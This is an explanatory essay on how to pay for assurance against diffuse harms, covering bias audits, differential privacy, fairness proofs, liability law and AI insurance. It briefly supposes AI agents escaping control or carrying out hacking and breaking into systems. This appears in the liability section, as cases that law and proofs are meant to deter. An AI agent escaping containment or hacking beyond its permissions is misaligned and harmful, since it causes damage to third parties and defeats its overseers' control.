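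## What changes when harm is spread thinly over many people?

When a drug pump delivers an overdose, the patient's family can see what happened and sue the maker, so the maker bears at least part of the loss. A maker may bear none of the loss from diffuse harm, which is spread over so many people, or is so hard to trace, that no single victim has reason or means to claim for it.

Suppose a fault in an online shop's learned pricing model makes it charge ten million customers in certain neighbourhoods $2 too much. Together they lose $20 million. If making a claim takes an hour and costs $20, none of them will bother, even if they are certain to win. Few will notice the overcharge anyway, because customers don't see what others pay.

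The shop keeps the extra money, so its incentives are worse than the pump maker's. A $0.9 million proof that prevented 80 percent of the overcharging would save customers $16 million and leave the shop $16.9 million worse off. Economists would count most of the $20 million as a transfer from customers to the shop, and only the sales lost to the higher price as a cost to society. If the model had instead steered people to products worth $2 less to them, most of the $20 million could be a real loss.

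An outsider could find the fault cheaply. If prices otherwise vary with a standard deviation of $10, a researcher who compared 400 purchases in the affected neighbourhoods with 400 elsewhere would have about an 80 percent chance of detecting a $2 gap. At $50 a purchase, the test would cost $40,000, which is 0.2 percent of the harm but far more than any customer would spend to recover $2.

### Physical harm can be diffuse too

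Whether victims can trace a harm is a separate question from whether the harm is physical, as the table shows.

| | Victims can trace it | Victims cannot trace it |
|---|---|---|
| **Physical** | A pump delivers an overdose | Air pollution causes heart disease |
| **Not physical** | A bank's software empties a customer's account | A hiring tool ranks women slightly too low |

If smoke from a power station raises the yearly risk of death by one in a million for ten million people, it kills about ten of them each year. Heart disease kills thousands of others in the same area, and no doctor can tell which ten deaths the smoke caused. Regulators therefore measure pollution at the chimney, where it is easy to trace.

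Harm can be large for each victim even when no victim can trace it. Suppose a hiring tool advances 50 percent of men to an interview but only 40 percent of equally qualified women. Out of 1,000 women, it rejects 600. At the men's rate it would have rejected 500, so 100 women lost an interview because of the gap, but none of the 600 can tell whether she is one of them.

### New York's bias audits

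New York City has tried to measure this harm in the tools that cause it. Its *Local Law 144 of 2021, Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2021) forbids employers to use certain automated tools for hiring or promotion unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. The city began enforcing the law in July 2023.

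The auditor calculates an impact ratio by dividing the share of one group that the tool selects by the share it selects of the most-selected group. In the example above, the ratio for women is 0.40/0.50, or 0.8. Federal agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of discrimination, although this "four-fifths rule" is only a rule of thumb. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so it allows an employer whose tool scores 0.5 to publish the result and keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

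The employer is responsible for the audit and usually pays for it, though the tool's vendor can commission one instead. The auditor must not have a financial interest in either company, but one of them still pays its fee. The city doesn't approve auditors or keep a list of them.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports that in the autumn of 2023, 155 students searched the websites of 391 employers as if they were looking for work, spending up to half an hour on each. They found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Among the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

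These figures don't show that the other employers broke the law, because each employer decides whether the law covers its tool. The law covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. An employer that gives a tool's score 40 percent of the weight, and an interview and a reference 30 percent each, needs an audit, but it wouldn't need one if it gave the score 33 percent and the interview 34. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them.

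The published audit results may be better than the unpublished ones. Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but several auditors told interviewers that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Publishing a bad result can give people evidence for a lawsuit, so employers with bad results have the most reason not to publish.

Employers can also influence the results. *Auditing Work* (2024) reports on interviews with 16 people involved in the audits. One auditor explained that the rules contain almost no guidance on choosing data, so someone acting in bad faith "could very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". Another described a client that had no data on applicants' sex and assumed an even split.

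For *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find. By November 2024 they had 116, covering about 2 percent of Fortune 500 companies. They found that missing data could often hide a ratio of selection rates below 0.8. For example, suppose a tool selects 100 of 200 men and 90 of 200 women, a ratio of 0.9. It also selects 20 of 100 applicants who didn't state their sex, and the audit leaves them out. If all 100 were women, the true ratio would be 0.73.

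Enforcement was weak too. The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, examined the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). City officials had found one problem in 32 companies' published audits, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 in the same audits. When the staff called the city's helpline about hiring tools, 75 percent of their calls never reached the right department.

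A rough calculation shows why an employer might ignore the law. Suppose an audit costs $20,000 and would reveal a bad result, and posting it carries a 10 percent chance of a $3 million lawsuit. Obeying the law then costs $320,000 on average. The highest fine for a year of violations is about $547,500, so if the city catches one violator in 17, ignoring the law costs about $32,000 on average.

That calculation may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the city agency has since gained a larger budget, more staff and a data analysis division, and it advises companies to list their automated hiring tools. Stricter enforcement would make hiding an audit riskier, but it wouldn't make a bad result unlawful under Local Law 144.

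The audits only measure how a tool treated past applicants, so they are not formal assurance. But they do show that an easy method isn't enough to get employers to publish results. An impact ratio takes a few divisions to calculate, and most employers in the study still didn't publish one.

### What epsilon means

Differential privacy is the clearest case of someone paying for a formal guarantee against a diffuse harm. Each table of statistics a government publishes may reveal a little about millions of people. People whose details leak this way will rarely find out, and could hardly prove which table revealed them.

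The guarantee compares two sets of data, D and D′, that differ in one person's record. A method M that publishes results from the data is differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

P(M(D) in S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) in S)

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much one person's record can change the probability of any result. A smaller ε means more privacy. At zero, the results would be useless because they would reveal nothing about anyone.

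Suppose 40 people live on a block. To publish this count privately, a computer adds random noise, where the probability of noise x is proportional to e^(–ε|x|). With ε = 1, it might draw –2 and publish 38. If one resident had been missing from the data, the true count would have been 39, and noise of –1 would have given the same answer. Noise of –1 is e (about 2.7) times as likely as noise of –2. An attacker who initially saw a 50 percent chance that this resident was missing could therefore raise that estimate to 73 percent, and no published count could raise it further.

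| ε | Most the odds can change | A 50 percent guess can become | Average error in the count | 95 percent of errors are below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 times | 52% | 10 people | 30 people |
| 0.5 | 1.6 times | 62% | 2 people | 6 people |
| 1 | 2.7 times | 73% | 1 person | 3 people |
| 2 | 7.4 times | 88% | 0.5 people | 1.5 people |
| 4 | 55 times | 98% | 0.25 people | 0.75 people |

An average error of ten people is a quarter of the population of a 40-person block but a negligible share of a large city's. Protecting privacy therefore reduces accuracy most for small places and small groups.

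Each additional publication weakens the privacy guarantee. If an agency published the same count a hundred times with fresh noise, anyone could average the published counts and get close to the true one. The values of ε add up, so ten tables at 0.1 each have a combined ε of at most 1. An agency has to set a total ε and divide it among everything it wants to publish.

### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau adopted differential privacy after its researchers tried to identify people from the 2010 census tables. They reconstructed a record for every resident, matched the records to commercial databases, and correctly identified about 52 million people, or 17 percent of the population. The demographers Steven Ruggles and David Van Riper objected that most of the matches in the Bureau's experiment would be expected by chance.

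Taxpayers paid for the new method as part of a census that cost about $14 billion. The method also made the data less accurate for the people who use it. The Bureau added no noise to state populations, which determine each state's seats in Congress. For smaller areas with 500 or more people, it aimed to get the largest racial or ethnic group's share of the population right to within five percentage points at least 95 percent of the time. Individual blocks could be much further off. The New York Times reported in 2022 that the tables showed 14 people living in a bend of the Chicago River.

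Alabama sued to stop the new method, though the case was eventually dropped. Many data users feared that the tables for drawing voting districts would be unusable. After complaints about a test version, the Bureau raised ε for the tables about people from 10.3 to 17.14. At 17.14, one person's record could in principle change the odds of a result by a factor of about 28 million. This worst-case figure adds up the privacy loss from every table, and real attackers would probably learn much less. That belief rests on experiments rather than on the guarantee, which rules out very little when ε is so large.

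In June 2026, the Commerce Department, which oversees the Census Bureau, banned adding noise to new statistics. Georgetown CCF's *Change to Census Data Processing Methods Threatens Health Policy Research* (2026) points out that the order took effect immediately and without public comment. According to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026), the remaining methods are coarsening, which means publishing less detail (for example, by rounding), and, as a last resort, withholding data. A department spokesperson said that "indiscriminate" noise had undermined confidence in the statistics.

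The order rules out differential privacy, because a method without randomness can satisfy the definition only if it publishes the same thing whatever the data are. Coarsening the data can still protect people, but we can't assign an ε to that protection.

Coarsening also reduces accuracy. With ε = 1, the published count for the block of 40 people would typically be off by one, while rounding to the nearest 50 would put it off by ten. John Abowd, the Bureau's former chief scientist, told NPR that the ban is "guaranteed to reduce the level of detail drastically" (*A Trump push to cut 'statistical noise' could mean less data*, Michigan Public, 2026). Data users were among the critics of the noise in 2020, but several of their organisations objected to the ban in the Population Association of America's *Statement on Commerce's Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026). They expect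 less privacy, less usable data, or both.

### How much privacy should a country buy?

In *An Economic Analysis of Privacy Protection and Statistical Accuracy as Social Choices*, Abowd and Schmutte (2018) treat the choice of ε as an economic problem. An agency with a fixed set of data can't increase both privacy and accuracy once its method is efficient. It should keep adding privacy until the benefit of a little more privacy equals the harm from the accuracy lost.

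Privacy and accuracy are both public goods in this model. Everyone in the data gets the same privacy protection, set by ε, and one person's use of a published table doesn't stop others from using it. The agency should therefore add up what a change is worth to everyone. Suppose cutting ε from 1 to 0.5, which strengthens privacy but adds error, is worth ten cents to each of 300 million people, or $30 million in total. The agency should make the change if the extra error leads to government and business decisions that are $20 million worse, but not if they are $50 million worse. No individual would pay the ten cents voluntarily, because they would get the same protection if others paid.

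Nobody knows whether the right figure is one cent, ten cents or a dollar. Abowd and Schmutte conclude that further progress depends on learning what people would pay for privacy and for accuracy. They explain why a market won't supply the right amount, but an agency still has to guess those values. Abowd also led the Bureau's adoption of differential privacy, so their framework comes partly from an advocate of the method.

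A market may provide too little accuracy rather than too little privacy. *Suboptimal Provision of Privacy and Statistical Accuracy When They are Public Goods* (2019) models a private company that publishes statistics under a guarantee of differential privacy, and proves that the statistics will be less accurate than would be best for society, because customers pay only for the benefit they get themselves, although others benefit too.

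### Proving that a small model is fair

Researchers can already prove some kinds of fairness for small models. One kind, individual fairness, requires that two people who differ only in a protected characteristic, such as sex, get the same result. A verifier can compare two copies of a network on inputs that differ only in sex, and use bounding and splitting to prove that their answers always agree. *Correct-By-Construction* (2025) instead keeps a network individually fair throughout training. *Provable Fairness Repair for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) is about correcting unfair networks.

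Group fairness compares results across whole groups, as the impact ratio does, so proving it requires a mathematical description of the population as well as the model. Albarghouthi, D'Antoni and colleagues (2017) built FairSquare, a tool that can use both to prove or disprove fairness for small models. Bastani, Zhang and Solar-Lezama (2019) used random sampling instead, accepting a tiny chance of a wrong verdict, and handled a network more than 100,000 times the size of any verified for fairness before. Model size is therefore less of an obstacle here than in the worst-case proofs described earlier. But if the description of the population is wrong, the guarantee may not hold for real applicants.

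A tool can provably meet one standard of fairness and badly fail another. Suppose a hiring tool isn't given applicants' sex, rejects everyone with a career gap, and selects half of the rest. Individual fairness is then trivial to prove, because changing only an applicant's sex doesn't affect the result. But if 10 percent of men and 40 percent of women have a gap, the tool selects 45 percent of men and 30 percent of women, an impact ratio of 0.67.

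### Why fairness criteria conflict

Better engineering can't always remove such conflicts. Suppose a lender uses a model to decide which loan applicants to refuse. Groups A and B each have 100 applicants, and 50 in group A and 20 in group B would fail to repay.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would not repay | 50 | 20 |
| Applicants refused | 50 | 20 |
| Refused applicants who would not have repaid | 40 | 16 |
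| Share of refusals that are correct | 80% | 80% |
| Share of non-payers that the model catches | 80% | 80% |
| Good borrowers wrongly refused | 10 of 50 (20%) | 4 of 80 (5%) |
| Share of applicants approved | 50% | 80% |

The lender can truthfully say that its refusals are equally reliable for both groups and that it catches non-payers equally often. But the model wrongly refuses good borrowers in group A four times as often as good borrowers in group B. Its impact ratio for approvals is 0.63, so it also fails the four-fifths rule.

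Alexandra Chouldechova showed in 2017 that this follows from arithmetic. Let p be the share of a group who would not repay, c the share of them that the model catches, and v the share of its refusals that are correct. The model correctly refuses a share pc of the group. Since those are a fraction v of all refusals, it wrongly refuses a share pc(1 – v)/v. Good borrowers make up 1 – p of the group, so the proportion of them that it wrongly refuses is

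p/(1 – p) × c × (1 – v)/v

If c and v are the same for both groups but p differs, the proportions must differ too, unless the model makes no wrong refusals or catches nobody. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan proved a similar result in 2016 for models that give scores instead of yes-or-no answers. Three common fairness criteria can all hold only if the groups have equal underlying rates or the model predicts perfectly.

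The lender could make the error rates equal by setting a different cut-off for each group. But two applicants who differed only in their group could then get different decisions, which violates individual fairness and may be illegal.

Both papers followed a dispute over COMPAS, a tool that some American courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016, the news organisation ProPublica reported that, among people who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants as higher risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The company that sold the tool replied that a given score meant about the same risk for both groups. Both claims could be true because Black defendants in the data had a higher recorded rate of reoffending. That rate may reflect how heavily the police watch different neighbourhoods, and no proof about the model can correct for that.

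### Would free proofs solve the problem?

Imagining that proofs cost nothing is one way to separate the effect of money from the effect of having no agreed specification.

The online shop would still not want a proof, because the overcharging makes it money. The specification could be simple, such as that the price must not depend on anything about the customer. Engineers could prove that the pricing program never receives such data, much as the seL4 team proved that information can't leak between programs. Almost the whole gap for pricing therefore comes from incentives. The New York City Council has passed a ban on personalised pricing, according to WilmerHale, and such a ban gives companies a rule and an incentive to follow it.

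New York's rules on hiring specify what to measure but not what result is acceptable. The calculation is so cheap that weak incentives and loose definitions probably explain most of the missing audits. Because the rules set no minimum ratio, even a published audit offers applicants little protection.

The census had a precise definition of privacy and a buyer with public money, but no agreement on how much accuracy to give up. Cheaper proofs would not have settled that dispute, and a later administration rejected the method entirely.

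Lending is the clearest case of a missing specification. If proofs were free, each lender could pick a fairness criterion its model already met, prove that the model meets it, and advertise the model as "proved fair". The lender in the table could do this today without lying. Until a legislature or regulator chooses among the criteria, spending more on proofs of fairness would mostly pay for such advertisements.

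Nobody has measured how much of the overall gap comes from each cause. On this evidence, incentives are the main obstacle where the rule is easy to state, as with pricing. For fairness in lending and hiring, the first obstacle is disagreement over what to require. Settling it takes a political decision that costs little money but leaves some people worse off.

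## Can liability and insurance make developers pay?

A legislature can make developers pay for the harm their products cause and let them work out which precautions are worth the money, rather than deciding for them how much assurance to buy.

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made the classic case for this approach in *The Costs of Accidents* (1970). He argued that the cost of an accident should fall on whoever could have avoided it most cheaply. Coleman, in *The Costs of The Costs of Accidents*, calls Calabresi's book the most important in fifty years on the theory of tort, the law on when people must pay for harm they do to others.

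The pump's maker is usually the cheapest avoider of overdoses caused by faulty software. Over ten years, the AI-written proof in the earlier example costs $0.9 million, while 500 hospitals would spend $100 million if each spent $20,000 a year on having nurses check the pump's doses by hand. But a hospital can stop its staff from running pumps in a mode without dose limits more cheaply than the maker can, so Calabresi's argument doesn't make the developer responsible for every overdose.

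The principle is harder to apply when both sides can take precautions. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) points out that it assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. *Least-Cost Avoidance* (Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa) shows that both parties may take too little care if they can't tell which of them a court will hold responsible. That could happen when one company trains an AI agent and another gives it access to a customer database, since either could limit what the agent can reach.

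### Negligence and strict liability

Under strict liability, whoever causes an accident pays for it, however careful they were. Under negligence, they pay only if they took less care than the court thinks they should have. Negligence is the more common rule, and strict liability applies mainly to especially dangerous activities such as using explosives (Shavell, 2008, *Liability for accidents*).

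The best-known test for negligence comes from a case about a barge that broke loose in New York Harbor in 1944. A tanker's propeller made a hole in it, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Nearby tugs could have kept it afloat, but the barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours and nobody noticed the leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that an owner has a duty to take a precaution if

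B < P × L

where B is the burden of the precaution, P is the probability of an accident and L is the loss. Hand put no numbers into the formula, but held that the owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in daylight.

Hand's test is the earlier cost-benefit rule, except that a judge applies it and counts everyone's losses. The pump's proof costs $0.9 million and prevents $1.6 million of expected loss, so a maker that leaves it out is negligent under this test.

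In theory, both rules lead the maker to buy the right amount of care. Suppose the maker could pay another $0.6 million for a second team to repeat the work, which would halve the remaining risk. The table shows the expected costs over ten years if the court sets the standard of care at one proof.

| The maker buys | Cost of care | Expected harm | Total cost to society | Maker pays under strict liability | Maker pays under negligence |
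|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary tests only | $0 | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million | $2 million |
| Tests and a proof | $0.9 million | $0.4 million | $1.3 million | $1.3 million | $0.9 million |
| Tests, a proof and a second team | $1.5 million | $0.2 million | $1.7 million | $1.7 million | $1.5 million |

The maker's cheapest choice under either rule is the single proof, which is also the cheapest for society.

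Negligence requires a court to decide how much care was worth taking, as well as to measure the harm, which is all that strict liability requires. For AI, that means judging what a proof would have cost and achieved. Shavell notes that if courts make mistakes about this, some companies will spend too much on care to avoid being wrongly found negligent.

Under negligence, patients also bear the remaining $0.4 million of harm. If there are 10,000 pumps, each is $40 cheaper than it would be if its price covered that harm, so the maker sells too many. Strict liability corrects this and gives the maker a reason to take precautions that a court would never think to ask about.

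### When the threat of damages is too weak

*Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1983) lists four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the company could pay for the harm, whether anyone would sue, and how much each system costs to run.

A companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, puts the second and third into a formula. A company that spends x on care chooses x to minimise

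x + p(x) × q × min(h, y)

where p(x) is the chance of an accident, q is the chance that victims sue, h is the harm and y is everything the company owns. If the company is certain to face a lawsuit and can afford to pay, this is the same as minimising the total cost to society. Otherwise it spends too little.

If the pump's maker owns only $50 million, a $200 million accident would bankrupt it. But like the maker in the earlier example, it would bear at most a quarter of the loss, so it wouldn't buy the $0.9 million proof. Even a rich maker would refuse if only half of such accidents led to a lawsuit, because the proof would then save it only $0.8 million.

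Courts can make up for accidents that never lead to a lawsuit by raising the damages in those that do. If only half of all accidents lead to a claim, doubling the damages restores a company's incentive to prevent them. This doesn't work if the company already can't pay the original damages.

The table applies the conditions to three kinds of harm.

| | Pump overdoses | An online shop's $2 overcharges | A catastrophe caused by AI |
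|---|---|---|---|
| Total harm | $200 million | $20 million | $1 trillion |
| Can the company pay? | Only if it is large | Yes | No |
| Will victims sue? | Usually | Not individually | Survivors would, if the courts still work |
| Can they show the cause? | Often, from the pump's records | Only with the shop's data | Perhaps not, if several systems played a part |

Liability works best for the pump. For the shop, the chance of an individual lawsuit is close to zero. Lawyers or public officials can combine the claims into one case, but lawsuits are an expensive way to return small sums. Shavell cites estimates that the legal system uses up a dollar or more in lawyers' fees, time and other costs for every dollar victims receive.

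Some victims would sue but can't prove what caused their harm. Civil courts usually require proof that the defendant more likely than not caused it. In the earlier hiring example, a biased tool rejected 600 women, 100 of whom would otherwise have had an interview. Each woman's chance of being one of the 100 is about 17 percent, so none of them could win under the usual test. Shavell (1983) analyses cases like this in *Uncertainty Over Causation and the Determination of Civil Liability*. One answer is to make the employer pay each woman 17 percent of the value of a lost interview, so that its total payment roughly equals the harm it did. Another, used in discrimination law, is to accept statistics about the whole group as evidence.

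In a catastrophe, a developer can pay damages only up to the value of its assets. Suppose a developer worth $100 billion runs a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that removes 80 percent of this risk prevents $80 million of expected harm a year but reduces the developer's own expected losses by only $8 million, so the developer would refuse to pay $20 million a year for it.

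The law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts provide some of that missing incentive before a catastrophe happens, by awarding punitive damages in smaller cases where the same failure could have led to one. If an escaped AI agent did $1 million of damage but had a 1 in 10,000 chance of doing $1 trillion, the court would add $100 million, which a large developer can pay. But the court would have to estimate the 1 in 10,000 chance, and the first serious failure might be the catastrophe itself.

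Regulation doesn't depend on a company's wealth or on lawsuits, but regulators know less about each company than the company does. Suppose two makers' risks fall with spending as in the earlier Gordon-Loeb example. One faces an expected loss of $0.5 million and should spend nothing more on safety, while the other faces $4.5 million and should spend $1 million. A regulator who knows only the average would require both to spend about $618,000. In Shavell's model, it is therefore often best to combine regulation with liability, setting a lower minimum standard for everyone and using liability to make the riskier companies do more.

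### The new European rules

The EU's new product liability rules, set out in *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), cover products that companies place on the market from 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to earlier products. The new definition of a product includes software, and DataGuidance's *Product Liability Directive published in EU Official Journal* (2024) notes that AI developers count as manufacturers.

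Liability under the directive is strict in the sense that the victim doesn't have to show carelessness. The victim does have to show that the product was defective, meaning less safe than people are entitled to expect or than the law requires, and that the defect caused the harm. Three changes make this easier with complex software:

- A victim with a plausible case can ask the court to order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company fails to do so, the court presumes that the product was defective.
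- The court also presumes a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of harm, or obviously malfunctioned in normal use.
- If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim only has to show that a defect, or its link to the harm, is likely.

The company can try to rebut each of these presumptions.

The second change could make the AI Act matter more. Once the Act's safety requirements apply in 2028, a medical-device maker that ignored one could face a presumption of defect as well as a fine.

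The directive also exempts volunteers who publish open-source code outside any business, but a manufacturer that builds their code into a product is liable for the code's defects. The pump's maker therefore has a reason to help pay for proofs about the libraries it uses.

The directive doesn't cover most diffuse harm. It compensates individuals for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that isn't used only for work, and the destruction of personal data files. It doesn't cover an overcharge, a lost interview, or the costs of a company whose systems an AI agent has broken into.

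A second law might have helped with some of these. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims, including discrimination claims. It would have let courts order disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a developer's fault had caused the system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. People with such claims now depend on each country's law.

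### Defects that nobody could discover

A company can escape liability under the directive if it proves that the "objective state of scientific and technical knowledge" did not allow anyone to discover the defect. Member states may remove this defence for particular kinds of product, and those that already had stricter rules may keep them.

Better verification tools weaken the defence, because its wording concerns whether a defect was discoverable, not whether looking for it was worth the cost. AI models have now found memory errors in open-source libraries by trying to prove the libraries safe, so a company will struggle to argue that nobody could have found a similar error in its own code. The defence is still plausible for a neural network too large for any verifier, if testing would not have revealed the defect either.

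The relevant period can extend beyond the sale, because the directive also includes the time when the product remained under the manufacturer's control, and being able to supply software updates counts as control. A fault that nobody could have found in 2027 may be discoverable in 2029, and a manufacturer that still updates the pump could then lose the defence.

### Is a chatbot a product in American law?

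American liability law comes mostly from the states. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026) explains that courts have usually regarded software as a service, so it is unclear whether they will treat language models as products and apply strict product liability to them.

The leading case concerned a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after using Character.AI, an app in which people talk to AI characters. His mother sued the app's developer and Google. In May 2025, a federal court in Florida let the case proceed. According to Winston & Strawn's *Is an AI Chatbot a Product*, the court treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about ideas or expressions within it. Lawyers disagree about how much this decided. Mondaq's *How Generative AI Cos Can Navigate Product Liability Claims* describes it as still an open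 question whether the chatbot was a product. The law firm McGuireWoods reports that Character.AI agreed to settle in January 2026, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

More cases are coming. Bernard and Hendrix (2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*) count eight complaints from state attorneys general and five from private plaintiffs in one week of October. Attorneys general can sue over harm to many residents at once, which partly makes up for victims who would never sue on their own. OpenAI is contesting such claims. In a case about the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, it argues that it couldn't have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

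Even if OpenAI loses these cases, they may create little demand for proofs. The cases are about what a chatbot said to someone, and nobody has a specification for harmless conversation that a proof could use. Damages would instead give developers a reason to pay for testing, monitoring and age checks.

Some proposals in Congress concern behaviour that is easier to specify. A bill from Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy would make the developers and operators of AI agents civilly and criminally liable for hacking incidents (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models’ actions, lawmakers say*). Its supporters argue that this would give companies more incentive to prevent attacks (Law360, *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*). A developer worried about such a law could pay for a proof that its agents can't open a connection outside the test network.

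Representative Lori Trahan's draft CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Dick Durbin introduced in 2025, would classify AI systems as products under federal law.

Senators have also discussed a federal duty of care. The commerce secretary could ask developers to show that they are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). A formal proof would be only one way to do so. The same draft would override state AI laws, according to Stan's *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (2026). Depending on the final wording, developers might gain a single national standard and face fewer claims under state law.

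### Would a proof help in court?

In a negligence case, a proof is good evidence that the maker took care to ensure the property it proves. Under strict liability, taking care is not a defense, so the proof helps only if it shows that the product wasn't defective or didn't cause the harm. Suppose a drug pump delivers 60 milligrams in an hour. The maker could use its proof to show that the software never commanded more than 15, but if a faulty motor caused the overdose, the maker is still liable. If the patient received 14 milligrams but needed 3, the proof is irrelevant because it only shows that the software stayed within the 15-milligram limit.

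A proof can also help someone suing the maker, since its list of assumptions shows which dangers the maker had considered, such as worn motors. An abandoned proof is worse for the maker, because the records may show that its engineers suspected a fault and stopped looking. A European court could order the maker to disclose those records. Some companies may therefore prefer not to attempt a proof, much as some employers in New York prefer not to publish a bias audit.

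Fifteen years before the barge case, Hand faced a question similar to whether a maker can be at fault for leaving out an available proof. In March 1928, two tugs towing coal barges sailed into a gale off New Jersey, and two of the barges sank. Radio forecasts had warned of worsening weather, but the tugs had no working receivers. Only one company in the trade supplied receivers to its tugs. Hand (1932), in *The Tj Hooper*, held the tugs liable anyway, because a whole industry may have "unduly lagged in the adoption of new and available devices".

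The comparison with proofs is close but not exact. Hand stressed that a radio cost little and worked reliably, and other tugs had turned back after hearing the forecast. A $15,000 proof that a widely used library has no memory errors is somewhat like the radio, but a $1.8 million hand-written proof is not. The EU directive gives makers some protection here, since a product isn't defective merely because a better one is on sale.

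AI could make it easier for victims to show that a proof would have helped. After an accident, their experts could run a proving tool on the old version of the program and see whether the attempt exposed the fault. The maker could answer that the experts knew which property to check only because the accident had happened. There seems to be no reported case of a court finding a company negligent for not buying a formal proof.

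### What insurance does to the incentive

A company that expects to pay damages will often insure against them. If the insurer can see how careful the company is, insurance needn't weaken the company's incentive to take care, because each precaution lowers the premium by as much as it lowers the expected claims. But a fully insured company gains nothing from taking care if the insurer can't see it. Shavell explains that insurers then usually sell only partial cover, so that the company still bears part of any loss.

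Suppose the pump's maker faces expected claims of $1 million a year, including $200,000 from software faults. A proof that removes 80 percent of the software risk should lower the premium by $160,000, or 16 percent. The proof costs $300,000 to write and $60,000 a year to maintain, so the maker would recover its money in three years. But insurers usually set premiums one year at a time, so the maker can't be sure the discount will last.

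An insurer can run the proof checker itself instead of trusting the developer. But to set the premium discount, it still has to judge what the theorem covers and estimate how likely a fault was before the proof, which is no easier for the insurer than for the developer.

AI creates another problem for insurers because many customers use the same model. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1 percent chance a year of a $1 million claim. If the claims are independent, the insurer can expect about ten a year and will rarely see more than 20. But if all the companies rely on one model, and a single fault would affect them all, the insurer has a 1 percent chance of 1,000 claims in the same year. The average number of claims per year is still ten, but a reserve of $20 million would cover only 2 percent of the $1 billion owed in that year.

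Some insurers have begun to exclude AI risks from their policies. W. R. Berkley drafted an "absolute" AI exclusion for several kinds of professional and management liability policy in 2025. That November, the Financial Times reported that Berkley, AIG and Great American had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI risks, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions at that point. In January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from general liability cover. An exclusion gives a company a stronger incentive to prevent harm if it can afford to compensate victims, but if it can't, the victims may receive nothing.

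Other insurers sell policies written for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018. In 2025, Armilla began to offer cover that can pay when an AI tool performs much worse than it did at first. Insurers at Lloyd's of London back this cover. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that launched the same year, audits AI agents against its own standard and arranges insurance for them.

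These insurers rely mainly on tests and audits, which are suited to assessing a model's average performance. Insurers seldom publish how they price individual policies, so it is unclear whether any of them charges less for a formal proof. Cyber insurers already link cover to security measures, commonly asking whether a customer uses basic protections such as a second login step.

Companies that can't pay for the harm they might do also have little reason to insure against it. Full cover for the pump's software would cost at least $200,000 a year, but a maker with $50 million of assets would lose only $50,000 a year on average without it. Governments can make insurance compulsory, as most do for drivers. The maker would then pay a premium based on the whole harm, and a proof would again be worth buying if the insurer took it into account.

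### A pool for catastrophes

No insurer would promise to pay out $1 trillion. The United States faced a smaller version of this problem in the 1950s, when companies would not build nuclear power stations without protection from unlimited claims. The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 combined private insurance with a government guarantee and a cap on liability.

Congress later replaced most of the government's share with money from the industry. The operator of each large nuclear site must buy $500 million of private insurance. If an accident costs more, the owners of all the country's reactors must contribute up to about $166 million per reactor, in yearly instalments. The insurance and the contributions from 95 reactors would together provide about $16.3 billion. In a serious accident, operators give up most of their legal defences, so victims don't have to prove negligence. Insurers paid about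 $71 million in claims and legal costs after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, and reactor owners have never had to make the additional contributions.

Because each nuclear plant owner could have to pay for another's accident, they all have a reason to watch one another. After Three Mile Island they founded an institute that inspects and grades every plant, and a utility-owned insurer considers those grades when it prices cover for damage to the plants.

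Critics object most often to the cap. In 2016, the Japanese government estimated the cost of the Fukushima disaster at ¥21.5 trillion, or roughly $190 billion, more than ten times what the American pool could pay. The cap therefore works as a subsidy of uncertain size. The economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put it at about $22 million per reactor a year in 1990, while the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000 in 2008. Contributions to the pool are also the same for safe and dangerous reactors, and reactor designers are largely protected from claims.

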